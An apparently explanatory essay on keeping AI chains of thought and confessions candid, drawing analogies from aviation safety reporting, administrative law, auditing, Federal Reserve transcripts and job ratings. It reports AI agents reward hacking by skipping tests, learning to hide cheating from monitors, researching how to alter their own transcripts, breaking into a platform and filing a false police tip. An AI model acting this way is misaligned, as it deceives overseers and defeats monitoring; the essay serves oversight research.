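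### Can a developer keep one channel for each?

Rewarding an explanation is better than leaving it unrewarded when the grader can check it against something the text can't change, such as hidden tests or the model's answer to an altered question. A true explanation then tends to earn more reward than a persuasive but false one. In earlier experiments, this kind of aligned reward left monitorability intact. When the grader can rely only on its own impression, an unrewarded explanation is safer. It is also more likely to reveal something nobody thought to ask about.

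For many purposes, a developer can both keep the CoT out of every reward and train confessions separately. Barak and colleagues describe the two as complementary. In OpenAI's monitorability tests, a monitor often did worse with a confession than with the CoT, but confessions helped in some cases. Confessions were poorly suited to some of those tests, which looked for the influence of hints or biases rather than wrongdoing. They also worked when the model had no CoT, so they may become more useful as models do more without written reasoning.

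The main threat to this arrangement is that the same weights produce both texts. In the Qwen experiments, penalising admissions in a summary also made them rarer in the CoT. Rewarding honest confessions might instead make the CoT more candid, but a developer would have to test for this. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids the problem by training honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the main model works. Training the adapter therefore cannot change how the main model reasons or acts.

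The developer also has to keep its promise not to hold confessions against the model. If it releases whichever version confesses least, for example, it could be selecting the least honest one. Using confessions to find and close loopholes is less risky. Closing a loophole lowers the rewards for later hacks but not the reward for the confession that exposed it, so only a model that plans beyond the current attempt would have a reason not to confess.

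Mutual-information training doesn't fit this division, because it rewards the CoT itself. It makes the most sense for a model whose CoT has already become uninformative, because the developer then has less to lose.

Separate channels also let the developer check one against the other. The confession grader should not see the CoT during training, so that the model isn't rewarded for making the two agree. After training, investigators can compare them. If the CoT contains a plan to cheat but the confession denies cheating, investigators have a specific case to examine, which may reveal a type of misconduct that the grader can't recognise.

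## When does the law shield a person's account, and when does it demand reasons?

Lawmakers tend to shield people's accounts of their own actions when investigators need them to prevent further accidents, and to demand reasons when someone has made a decision that others may want to challenge. In the United States, a pilot can describe a mistake to NASA without giving the aviation regulator evidence for a penalty. A federal agency that ends a programme has to say why, and a court can set the decision aside if the stated reason is inadequate.

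### Accounts kept out of punishment

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Another airline's crew had narrowly survived the same misunderstanding weeks earlier, but the warning had not spread beyond that airline. *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, traces the national reporting system to an investigation of a 1974 crash that exposed this failure to share information.

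The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can penalise them, started the system in April 1975. Within four months it agreed to let NASA, which has no power over pilots, receive the reports instead. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that an outside recipient would ensure anonymity and so bring in more information.

Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace and sends NASA a written account on a form with an identification strip. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it without keeping a copy, then deletes anything else that could identify the people involved. The FAA may not use the report, or information derived from it, in enforcement action. It can still act if it learns of the violation from another source, such as radar.

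The pilot can use the returned strip to prove that they reported the incident within ten days. With this proof, even if the FAA finds a violation, it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence, provided that the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no violations in the previous five years.

The strip proves only that the pilot filed a report, so a persuasive report earns no more leniency than a clumsy one. A developer could copy this by rewarding an agent for submitting a report after the fact, without scoring its contents. The agent would have no incentive to embellish, but also none to write more than the minimum.

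A cockpit voice recorder is a closer parallel to the chain of thought (CoT), because it captures what the crew say while they are flying, whether or not they would have reported it. Under the U.S. Code, a party to a lawsuit cannot normally obtain the recording. A judge can release it after a private review, but only if the party could not get a fair trial with the available transcript. The judge must then restrict its use to that case. The FAA does not use these recordings to fine pilots or suspend their licences.

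Similarly, Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main international treaty on civil aviation, makes prevention the sole objective of an accident investigation and calls for blame to be settled in separate proceedings. Investigators do not release witness statements or cockpit recordings unless a designated authority decides that disclosure matters more than the harm it may do to that investigation and later ones.

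Some exclusions have little to do with candour. By statute, no part of an accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US crashes, may be used as evidence in a civil suit for damages. NTSB's *Testimony of Board Employees* (2014) applies this only to the report containing the Board's own conclusions, such as the probable cause, and allows courts to admit its investigators' factual reports. Alan Armstrong Law, an aviation law firm, contrasts this reading with the statute's plain wording. The NTSB explains that Congress wanted to keep the Board out of lawsuits and to keep it from influencing them too much. The exclusion therefore protects the court's independence but not witnesses, whose factual accounts may still reach the court.

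Medicine has a legal shield that does aim to encourage candour. A 2005 US Act protects certain information to encourage people to report and analyse medical errors, according to the US health department's *Understanding Confidentiality of Patient Safety Work Product*. The protected material, called patient safety work product in the U.S. Code, includes analyses that a hospital prepares for an outside patient safety organisation. It also includes deliberations inside the hospital's own safety system that never go to such an organisation, according to the American Health Law Association (2022).

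The Act does not protect the patient's medical record or any other original record, and a hospital cannot change that by sending a copy to the safety organisation. So a patient who sues can get the record of the treatment but usually not the hospital's later analysis of what went wrong. The Act also forbids employers from punishing staff for reporting in good faith.

| Record | Who may read it | Barred use | Main exceptions |
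|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation safety report | NASA; others once NASA has removed identities | FAA enforcement | Crimes and accidents |
| Cockpit recording | Accident investigators; the public sees parts of the transcript | Most use in lawsuits; FAA penalties | A judge finds it necessary for a fair trial |
| NTSB accident report | Anyone | Civil suits for damages | Investigators' factual reports remain usable |
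| Patient safety work product | The hospital, its safety organisation and authorised researchers | Lawsuits, professional discipline and public-records requests | Evidence of a crime, after a judge's private review; consent of every provider it identifies |

Whoever decides on punishment or damages still has other evidence, such as radar tracks, wreckage or medical charts. An output-only reward works the same way, because the grader can still judge what the agent did. These shields would be much harder to defend if the account were the only evidence of what happened. This is a warning for AI developers, because a monitor that reads only actions can miss misbehaviour that the chain of thought would reveal.

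### Does protection make people more candid?

In 2001, Denmark's parliament passed a law that protected aviation staff from punishment, in most cases, if they reported their own mistakes. Reports to Danish air traffic control rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year under the law, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international group of aviation safety specialists.

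The increase in reports can't all be credited to protection, because the law also made reporting compulsory and staff could be punished for not reporting. Controllers may have written more because they felt safe, because they had to, or because the campaign for the new law had persuaded them that somebody would read the reports.

In the American system, the FAA describes the waiver's limited immunity as an incentive to report, and AOPA notes that pilots often file to get it. But a pilot who wants only the dated strip can send in a few careful lines. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% of the reports enter the system's database. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how much investigators learn, though the reports left out may still be candid.

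Evidence from hospitals has the same limitation. In a 2019 survey by the US health department's inspector general, 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and 80% of those said the organisation's feedback had helped to prevent later harm. The survey measured hospitals' opinions of the service, but not whether protection led nurses and doctors to describe their errors more fully.

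To measure candour, researchers would have to compare people's accounts with an independent record, such as flight data, under different levels of protection. AI developers can run that experiment much more easily than aviation regulators, and some already have. Their experiments on rewarded reasoning are better evidence about AI agents' candour than fifty years of aviation reports.

### Reasons that a court can judge

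When an official uses a power granted by statute, the lawfulness of the decision depends partly on the official's reason for it. In the leading case, managers of a utility company bought some of its shares while it was being reorganised. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to let them convert those shares into stock in the new company on the same terms as other shareholders. It based its refusal on judge-made rules about managers' duties to shareholders.

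In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court found that those rules did not forbid the purchases. The SEC's lawyers argued that the agency's experience with such reorganisations justified the same result, but the SEC had not given that reason when it made its decision, so the Court sent the case back. The SEC then reached the same result based on that experience, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

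The managers lost in the end, and only the explanation had changed. The Chenery rule makes sense because Congress had given the choice to the SEC. If a court could uphold a decision for a better reason that it or the SEC's lawyers thought of later, the court or the lawyers would in effect be making the choice.

The Court applied the same principle to late explanations in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2017, the department decided to end a programme that gave protection from deportation to people who had come to the United States as children. Its acting head said the programme was unlawful. After a judge found this explanation inadequate, her successor wrote a second memorandum, which defended the original decision and added policy reasons.

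The Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to consider the new reasons. The department could expand on its original explanation or make a new decision for new reasons, but it could not defend the old decision with reasons it had found later. The Court judged the decision on the first memorandum alone and rejected it, partly because the department had not considered how people had come to rely on the programme.

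Justice Kavanaugh disagreed about the second memorandum. He thought the ban on late reasons should stop lawyers from inventing justifications in court, but should not stop a department head from explaining the department's decision more fully. His objection has some force, since an honest official may simply explain badly the first time. The majority's rule can hold such an official to that first explanation, but it means courts don't have to work out which late explanations are honest.

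An agent's after-the-fact report raises the same problem as the second memorandum, because the agent already knows about the complaint when it writes the report. The Regents rule would still allow anyone to ask for the report, but it would stop the developer from treating a reason that first appears there as the reason for the action.

### When may a court look behind the stated reason?

American courts that review an official's reasons normally don't ask whether the official really held them. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), businesses at the Kansas City stockyards challenged the maximum charges that the Secretary of Agriculture had set for them. The trial court let their lawyers question the Secretary about how he reached his decision, including how thoroughly he had studied the record. The Supreme Court ruled that the trial court should not have allowed this, and compared it to questioning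 a judge about how he reached a verdict.

Under the Morgan rule, courts judge whether the official explanation is good enough, and mostly don't ask whether it gives the real reasons for the decision. An official who acted from a bad motive can therefore win with a well-argued explanation. A grader that scores an agent's justification on its merits can likewise reward one that doesn't give the agent's real reasons.

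In 1971, the Supreme Court said courts could inquire into an official's thinking after a strong showing of bad faith. *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) shows how much evidence such a showing can require. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

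The government released more than 12,000 additional pages of documents. They showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after he took office, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. The Court concluded that the voting-rights explanation was contrived and sent the decision back. But it also found that the evidence before Ross could reasonably support asking the question, so the decision might have survived if he had given a genuine and lawful reason.

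Ross never testified, because the Supreme Court had blocked his deposition. His department's internal messages served as evidence instead. They were informative largely because their writers had not prepared them as the official justification. An investigator who compares an agent's CoT with the explanation it gave a reviewer is looking for the same kind of mismatch.

Courts also protect some internal government writing from disclosure. *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975) concerned the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records. The Supreme Court held that an agency may withhold advice written before a decision, because officials would give less frank advice if they expected the public to read it. But the agency must release documents that explain a final decision, including any earlier advice it adopts as its explanation.

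This comes closest to a general test for when the law shields an account and when it demands reasons. The same memorandum can be protected or not, depending on whether the agency relies on it to justify what it did. An AI's CoT resembles internal advice if the company keeps it for investigation. If the company sends it to a customer as the reason for a refusal, it becomes the company's official explanation, and the company has a strong incentive to make future CoTs read well.

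### Reasons owed to the person affected

Private companies must also give reasons for some decisions. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or tell them they can request them. Telling applicants only that they did not reach the required score is too vague. The official commentary on the Act's main regulation requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored.

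For a scoring system, the commentary suggests a method that needs no narrative. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed. In an invented example, an applicant scores 30 points below that average for time in their job, 20 below for recent late payments and 5 above for income. The lender would report short employment and late payments as the main reasons.

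These reasons are reliable because the lender calculates them from the system that made the decision. If a lender instead asked an AI agent to assess applications and then explain its refusals, it would have no guarantee that the explanations were accurate. The agent might write that the applicant's income was too low when something else had swayed it, and the lender would unknowingly give an inaccurate reason. A duty to give reasons therefore supports testing which factors change the agent's decision rather than trusting its explanation.

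European law takes a similar approach. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions about them. The case that tested this right began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the Court suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result could be. If the company claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which would weigh the customer's interest in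 an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

A company can often produce such an explanation by changing an applicant's details and running the assessment again. This gives the customer something to contest without requiring the agent to describe its own reasoning. The company also doesn't have to show the customer the CoT, so it can meet its duty without creating pressure that could distort a record its investigators need.

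Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, someone seriously affected by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems can ask the organisation using the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This applies even if a person made the final decision. The article's own start date was 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the requirements for the high-risk systems it covers, including the rules that classify them, until 2 December 2027. Article 86 may therefore be of little use before then.

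### How far does the comparison with people hold?

A legal shield influences people through their beliefs, so the FAA's arrangement with NASA would achieve little if pilots did not know about it or did not trust it. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, shapes a model's behavior according to what the reward actually depends on, whether or not the model knows what that is.

The difference matters most when confidentiality fails. Suppose NASA secretly passed 1.5% of its reports to the FAA, about the share of training attempts in which OpenAI used the affected grader for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Pilots would keep writing candidly until somebody found out, and then even those whose reports had stayed private might stop. A model is under pressure from the first reward that depends on its explanations, and announcing that the leak has ended doesn't undo what the model has already learned. The FAA can point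 to its statement that NASA has never breached confidentiality, but an AI developer needs evidence that its software has kept explanations out of rewards.

Exceptions also affect pilots and models differently. Pilots know that a safety report about an accident or a crime will reach the authorities, which can discourage them from writing one even if no prosecutor has ever used such a report. A rarely used exception for serious AI incidents would put no direct pressure on a model, as long as its use did not affect later rewards or the choice between versions of the model.

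But knowledge can matter to models too. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts METR's finding that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026 had researched how to alter their own transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them, though no such scorer existed. A shield for such models has to keep the text out of the reward and convince the models that it does, which makes it harder to build than NASA's.

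Lawmakers protect voluntary reports by pilots and nurses partly because those people could otherwise say nothing. A reasoning model usually writes something anyway, so a developer doesn't need to offer immunity to get a record. The developer would offer it in the hope of making the record more candid, but the legal evidence is weakest on whether protection has that effect.

### Who answers for what the agent did?

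Sanctions fall on people and companies. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* notes that the law imposes duties on persons, so it is currently unclear how an AI agent could break it. Allen and Gamper reject legal personality for AI systems and argue that liability must ultimately attach to natural or legal persons, according to their paper's abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026).

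A legal privilege for an agent's explanations would therefore protect the company that runs the agent. The company does fear sanctions, so it might welcome a rule that kept its agent's incriminating reasoning out of court. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) warn that AI that can't be monitored undermines accountability, and argue that advances in capability must not reduce our ability to scrutinise AI systems. They open with a series of incidents from that year, including the Hugging Face break-in and a false tip that Anthropic's agents submitted to a real police department.

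They write that this was the summer in which AI "turned guilty". Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, objects to this way of talking, in which the AI industry explains what models do by attributing intentions to them. The objection is a useful caution against reading a CoT as a confession. But the record is just as necessary, because a court that wants to hold a company responsible still has to find out what the agent did, what instructions it had and what the company could have noticed.

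Lawmakers have paid little attention to keeping such records. In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, LaRoche (2026) points out that US state laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what evidence they must keep.

Liability can also bring back the pressure that exclusion was meant to remove. If plaintiffs regularly win cases by quoting an agent's CoT, a company has a reason to train its models to write blander ones, even though the agent itself doesn't fear lawsuits. Applying the logic of the 2005 patient safety law wouldn't help. A company's later analysis of an incident might deserve protection, but the CoT is an original record, like a medical chart, and would remain open to the courts.

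The rule for cockpit recordings fits better. A judge could examine the CoT in private, release only what a fair trial required and forbid its use for anything else. This would reduce the company's incentive to tidy up the reasoning without letting the company hide evidence. Some incentive would remain, because a judge would be most likely to find the most damaging passages necessary for a fair trial.

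## What do auditing and published meeting records show about statements that count?

Financial auditors use managers' explanations without simply trusting them. They ask managers to explain the company's figures and record the answers, but they can't base their opinion on those answers alone. They use the answers to decide what to check, then rely on the other evidence they find. For an AI agent, this would mean reading its explanation to choose what to check, then approving or rewarding the action based on the results of the checks.

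Auditing standards set out what auditors should do, but they don't measure how people's statements change when more depends on them. Better evidence comes from the US Federal Reserve, whose policymakers learned in 1993 that the public would read their discussions, and from studies of how managers rate their staff.

### What auditors may do with a manager's word

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which many countries adopt with some changes. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies.

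Auditors use the term "inquiry" for questioning people who know the business. Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, inquiry among company staff is never enough by itself to show that a company's controls work. Under the Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 500 (Updated January 2020)*, the UK version of ISA 500, an answer may reveal an error in the accounts but ordinarily can't establish that there is none. This is close to the suspicion-only rule for AI agents, under which an explanation could get an action blocked but never approved. Auditing is slightly less strict, because a manager's statement that agrees with independent evidence adds to the auditor's confidence.

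AS 1105 also ranks sources. Evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is generally more reliable than evidence that comes only from inside the company, and evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly. Collecting more evidence doesn't make up for poor quality. Similarly, if a developer asks an agent five times why it deleted some branches, all five answers come from the same model, so their agreement shows that the model is consistent, but not that it is right.

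At the end of an audit, senior managers, usually including the chief executive and chief financial officer, sign a letter confirming what they have told the auditors. AS 2805, in *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, treats such statements as evidence but "not a substitute" for the auditors' own procedures. The Irish version of ISA 580 (IAASA, 2022) treats them as necessary but not sufficient on their own for any of the matters they cover. Even a reliable letter does not reduce the other evidence that auditors must gather, so managers can't get an easier audit by writing a more persuasive one.

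The letter is still useful. IAASB staff explain in the *Basis for Conclusions* (2008) that managers who change the wording or won't sign may alert the auditors to a serious problem. They add that having to put a statement in writing may make managers think about it more rigorously. Under PCAOB rules, auditors can't give a clean opinion if managers refuse to sign, and the refusal is ordinarily enough reason to withdraw or give no opinion.

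A manager's refusal to make a statement is more informative than an omission from an agent's chain of thought (CoT), because the auditors asked for that particular statement. A developer could test an agent similarly by asking it the same specific questions after every task. But a manager who signs a false letter risks legal trouble, while an agent risks nothing unless training has taught it that false answers have consequences.

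### One unusual sale, from inquiry to confirmation

Suppose a company's financial year ends on 31 December. On 30 December it records a $4 million sale to a distributor. None of its other sales that month exceeded $500,000. The auditing standard AS 1105 allows auditors to select items because they look unusual, so the auditors pick this sale and ask the sales director about it. The director says the distributor is expanding into a new region, needed the stock before January and bought it on the usual terms, with payment due in 60 days.

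The explanation is plausible, but the director might also have persuaded the distributor to take unwanted goods by privately promising to take them back. That would make this year's sales look better at the expense of next year's. The auditors record the explanation and work out what evidence would test it.

| What has to be true | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| The goods left the warehouse before the year ended | The carrier's delivery record |
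| The distributor wanted the goods | Its purchase order, and any returns in the following months |
| The payment terms were the usual ones | The signed contract, and payment within 60 days |
| There was no private agreement about returns | A written reply from the distributor, sent directly to the auditors |

Even documents need checking. If the company gives the auditors an electronic copy of the distributor's purchase order, AS 1105 requires them to test whether the company has altered it, or to test the controls that would prevent this.

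The contract can't rule out a private agreement, because the two sides would have kept any such agreement out of it. The FRC standard therefore suggests asking the other party. The auditors write to the distributor to ask what the terms were and whether anyone has modified them. The distributor replies directly to the auditors, so the director can't edit the reply.

Suppose the distributor replies that it may return unsold goods until 30 June. The auditors have to investigate the contradiction and consider whether they can still rely on the managers' other statements. They might examine the director's other late-December sales, and the company may have to remove some or all of the $4 million from this year's revenue. If the auditors can't resolve the contradiction, the AUASB's Australian version of ISA 580 requires them to reconsider their view of the managers' competence and integrity.

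If the distributor instead confirms the usual terms, the auditors can accept the sale based on the delivery record, the contract and the reply. They would still want the signed letter. For businesses where undisclosed terms are a risk, the PCAOB's sample wording has managers confirm that they have disclosed "all sales terms, including all rights of return". But the distributor could be part of the scheme and lie. The payment and any returns over the next few months would then be better evidence than its reply.

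### How an explanation can steer the search

The director in this example said nothing about returns. Auditors who tested only the director's claims would have confirmed the delivery, the new region and the 60-day terms, and missed the problem. The actual auditors found it because they knew how year-end sales tend to go wrong. Similarly, if an agent writes "these branches are already in the main branch", a reviewer may check whether that is true. The claim could be true even though the user had asked the agent to leave the remote branches alone.

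So a manager who can't win approval with an explanation may still influence what the auditors look at. Under its revised fraud standard, which takes effect on 15 December 2026, the IAASB (2025) requires auditors not to design procedures that favour evidence supporting the managers' account or leave out evidence against it. Developers can also choose some of the cases they check without regard to the explanation, as the calculations by Zhang and colleagues suggest.

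Random checks also let a developer estimate how often agents misbehave across all sessions. AS 1105 doesn't allow auditors to project the results from items they picked as suspicious onto all the others. Likewise, if a developer investigates 50 sessions with odd explanations and finds misconduct in 20, it can't use that result to estimate how often agents misbehave in sessions with ordinary explanations.

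The middle course also depends on auditors following the rules. The IAASB started to revise ISA 580 in 2004 partly because of concerns that auditors were relying too much on written statements. A busy person who reads a good explanation can easily stop checking. For simple claims, a developer can enforce the rule more strictly with software. For example, the software could approve a deletion only if it confirms that the branches have been merged into the main branch, whatever the agent wrote.

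### Claims that nobody else can confirm

A company's plans are harder to check than its sales. If managers plan to close a division, the auditors may find little evidence beyond what the managers tell them. In this situation the PCAOB has auditors obtain a written statement from the managers as evidence of their intent.

The IAASB is more reluctant to rely on the managers' word. Its earlier version of ISA 580 required written statements on important matters when auditors couldn't reasonably expect other evidence to exist. A few respondents to the consultation on the new version wanted to restore this requirement. The IAASB refused because the requirement might lead auditors to rely too much on the statements. It considered cases where no other evidence could be expected extremely rare, and decided that an auditor who encounters one should consider whether the missing evidence affects the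 opinion.

Such cases are common with AI agents. When an agent writes "I understood the request to include remote branches", no outside party can confirm what it understood. A developer following the PCAOB's approach could count the statement as some evidence, while one following the IAASB's would treat the point as unproven when making a decision. The IAASB's stricter approach suits a decision about whether to allow an irreversible deletion, especially because the user can usually say what they meant. An engineer investigating why the agent misread the request risks less by treating its account as a lead.

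These rules may change. In August, the IAASB (2026) proposed a revised ISA 500 with a new definition of audit evidence and stronger requirements for judging whether information is reliable. The consultation closes on 15 December 2026, and the IAASB aims to have final standards in the last quarter of 2027 (*Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027*, 2026).

### When Federal Reserve officials learned that people would read their words

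To measure how an audience changes what people say, researchers need a full record from before the speakers knew about the audience. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, has such a record. Its staff taped meetings to help them write the minutes, and kept typed transcripts going back to 1976. Members believed that the staff recorded over the tapes, and they didn't learn about the transcripts until October 1993. The committee was then under pressure from Congress to be more open, and the Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the transcripts after a delay of about five years.

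Before 1993, the committee had in effect the arrangement some people propose for AI agents. Everything was recorded, and the speakers expected no consequences from it.

Meade (2005), in *The FOMC: Preferences, Voting, and Consensus*, compared formal votes on interest rates with the meeting transcripts from years when Alan Greenspan was chairman. Members dissented in about 7.5% of votes but disagreed in discussion about 30% of the time. Someone who saw only the votes would have missed roughly three-quarters of the disagreement.

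Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used the transcripts to record whether each member voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposed interest rate, and compared meetings before and after the 1993 disclosure. Members became less likely to disagree openly once they knew the public would read what they said.

Comparing one committee before and after a single date can mislead. In early 1994 the committee also began to announce its rate decisions immediately, and Greenspan's reputation was growing, so members might have disagreed less because they trusted him more. In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) partly addressed this problem by comparing new members with veterans. They reasoned that new members have more to gain or lose from publication than veterans, whose abilities are already well known, so new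 members should change more if concern for reputation drives the change. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced all members equally, but not of anything else that influenced new members in particular.

The researchers used software to sort the language of Greenspan's 149 meetings into 40 topics, and looked separately at the two main parts of each meeting. In the first part, members described the state of the economy and could bring prepared remarks. In the second, they debated what to do about interest rates.

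After the disclosure, newcomers came better prepared relative to veterans, covering more topics and citing more figures in the discussion of the economy. But in the policy debate they participated less and covered a narrower range of topics, closer to Greenspan's. The same change in consequences therefore improved what newcomers said about the economy but made what they said about policy less independent.

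To compare these effects, the researchers measured influence by whether the topics a member raised turned up later in what colleagues said. Newcomers' influence grew, which suggests that the better preparation outweighed the conformity. However, a member can influence the conversation without being accurate, so the study can't show that the committee set better interest rates as a result.

Laboratory experiments can test accuracy because the experimenter knows the right answer. In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Fehrler and Hughes (2018) gave committee members private information of varying quality and changed how much outsiders could see of their discussions and votes. Transparency made the committees worse at pooling what they knew, although members revealed more than the researchers' theory had predicted. Participants had little chance to prepare, so the experiment measures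 the harm of publicity better than the benefit.

Developers also have easier ways to get careful work from an AI agent. The results of a central banker's decisions take years to appear and depend partly on luck, so publishing the discussion may be one of the few ways to reward careful work. A developer can often reward an agent for the result itself, such as deleting the right branches, which gives the agent a reason to check them first. The Federal Reserve evidence better supports rewarding explanations in work such as long-term research, where nobody can judge the result soon enough to use it in training.

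The delay of several years did not prevent the conformity, because people can anticipate a future reader. By contrast, a developer could read an agent's CoT the same day without putting pressure on it, as long as the reading had no effect on training or selection and the model did not reason about who might be reading.

### Job ratings that affect pay

There is much more evidence from managers' ratings of their staff, which organisations collect for different purposes. Some ratings help to decide pay or promotion, while others are used only to help employees develop or to help researchers test a hiring method. *Where All the Children Are Above Average*, a meta-analysis by Jawahar and Williams (1997), combined 22 studies with 57,775 participants. Ratings for pay or promotion were about a third of a standard deviation higher than ratings for research or development. If ratings follow a bell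 curve, the average rating for pay or promotion would be higher than about 63% of the ratings for research or development.

The difference was larger in real workplaces than in laboratories, and larger when practising managers rated their actual subordinates. Real consequences seem to matter more than being told to imagine them. Tests that only tell an AI model its explanation will be graded therefore call for caution, since being told about a reward may change the model's text much less than being trained on one.

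These managers were describing other people's work, and their own pay did not directly depend on the ratings. They may have wanted to avoid an argument or help their team. An agent rewarded for its own explanation has a more direct incentive, so we can't assume the effect would be the same size, though there is little reason to expect it to be smaller.

Higher ratings also aren't necessarily less informative. As with website owners who game a search ranking, the company loses information only when some managers inflate more than others. Greguras, Robie, Schleicher and Goff (2003) examined this in *A Field Study of the Effects of Rating Purpose on the Quality of Multisource Ratings* by measuring how much of the variation in ratings reflected real differences between the people rated, rather than differences between raters and random error.

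Employees' ratings of their bosses were more informative when they were for development than when they were for administrative decisions, because differences between the bosses accounted for a significantly larger share of the variation. The purpose made no difference when colleagues rated each other. Even the ratings for development were imprecise, since differences between raters and random error accounted for much more of the variation than differences between the people rated.

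A developer who wants to know whether a reward has damaged an agent's explanations should therefore check whether they still distinguish success from failure, as well as their average tone. Suppose an agent rates its own work 8 out of 10 when it succeeds and 5 when it fails. If training raises both ratings by one point, they distinguish the two outcomes as well as before. If training raises only the second rating, to 8, the average also goes up, but the agent now gives the same rating whether it succeeds or fails.

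## What can the record be used for without putting pressure on it?

A developer can use the record to investigate incidents and measure trends while putting very little pressure on what the agent writes. Using it to repair training tasks adds somewhat more pressure, and using it to reward individual explanations adds the most. No useful record is free of pressure, because a record is useful only if someone acts on it, and those actions can change what later models learn or which model the company releases.

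The pressure a use puts on the record depends on how directly its consequences feed back to the text. The table ranks six uses from least pressure to most, based on how each one works.

| Use of the record | How the consequence can return to the text | What limits the pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating an incident | Staff change later training because of what they find | The incident is over, so its reward is already fixed |
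| Measuring trends | Staff adjust training until a worrying total falls | One explanation barely changes a total |
| Repairing a training task | Staff close the loopholes agents write about and miss the others | A closed loophole pays nobody, candid or silent |
| Choosing between models | The company keeps the version whose text looks best | Choices are few, and only among existing versions |
| Blocking an action | A blocked training attempt earns less | A block changes no weights if the session stays out of training |
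| Setting the reward | Every update favours text that scores well | Only a grader that can check the text against other evidence |

Blocking could put much less pressure on the record of a deployed agent, provided the developer never trains on the agent's sessions. Blocking is riskier during training. Cloud found that discarding flagged attempts instead of penalising them does not prevent hacking that the monitor misses. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitoring classifier for its riskier training environments, which the company modified to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

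### Repairs can leave the silent cheating behind

When OpenAI's agent learned to skip its tests in the 2025 training run, staff patched the bugs behind each trick. OpenAI reports that the hacking rate fell sharply both times. A patch changes the task itself. Once exit(0) no longer passes the tests, the agent gains nothing by using it, whether or not its chain of thought (CoT) mentions the trick.

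But staff can repair only the loopholes they find. Suppose an agent exploits ten loopholes equally often and writes openly about seven of them in its CoT. Staff who rely on the CoT close those seven. Cheating falls by 70%, but the monitor, which used to catch 70% of the cheating, now catches none, even though the agent hasn't changed how it writes about any loophole. Further training then rewards only the cheating it doesn't mention. Staff therefore also have to look for loopholes without relying on the CoT, for example by inspecting randomly chosen tasks.

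Tests built from past failures also miss the kinds of failure that nobody has noticed. In 2026, OpenAI paused internal use of a new long-running model after several incidents and turned the failures it had observed into evaluations. Improving on those evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use, so the method works for failures that somebody notices.

### How much can one choice between models do?

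If a company trains eight versions of a model and releases one, its choice conveys at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. A training run with a million pass-or-fail attempts can convey up to a million bits. By this measure, choosing between models looks harmless.

The comparison ignores what the bits are about. With an output-only reward, nearly all of the million bits concern the agent's actions, whereas a company that picks the version with the most innocent-looking reasoning uses all three bits to select on the text. Suppose each of the eight versions independently has a one-in-eight chance of having learned to hide misconduct, and a version that hides it always has the cleanest-looking reasoning. A random choice releases such a version 12.5% of the time. Choosing the cleanest text releases one whenever any of the eight has learned to hide misconduct, which happens 1 − (7/8)⁸, or 66%,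 of the time.

The effects of choices also add up, because staff abandon some runs and change the settings of others, and the next model may learn from the output of the run they kept. But a reward can gradually produce reasoning that none of the eight versions would have written, which choosing among them cannot do.

MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example of why discarding models that fail a test can be safer than training models to pass it. Suppose 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues what its developers intend, and that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass the test. Out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones would pass, so a developer who discards each model that fails and keeps the first that passes has a 50% chance of an aligned model. If the developer instead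 penalises failing the test during training, and a small change is enough to fool the test, MacDermott expects the chance to stay near 10%.

The advantage depends on some ideas working when others don't. If they all fail for the same reason, discarding models achieves nothing. MacDermott also accepts that if 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the chance that a passing model is aligned is only about 2%.

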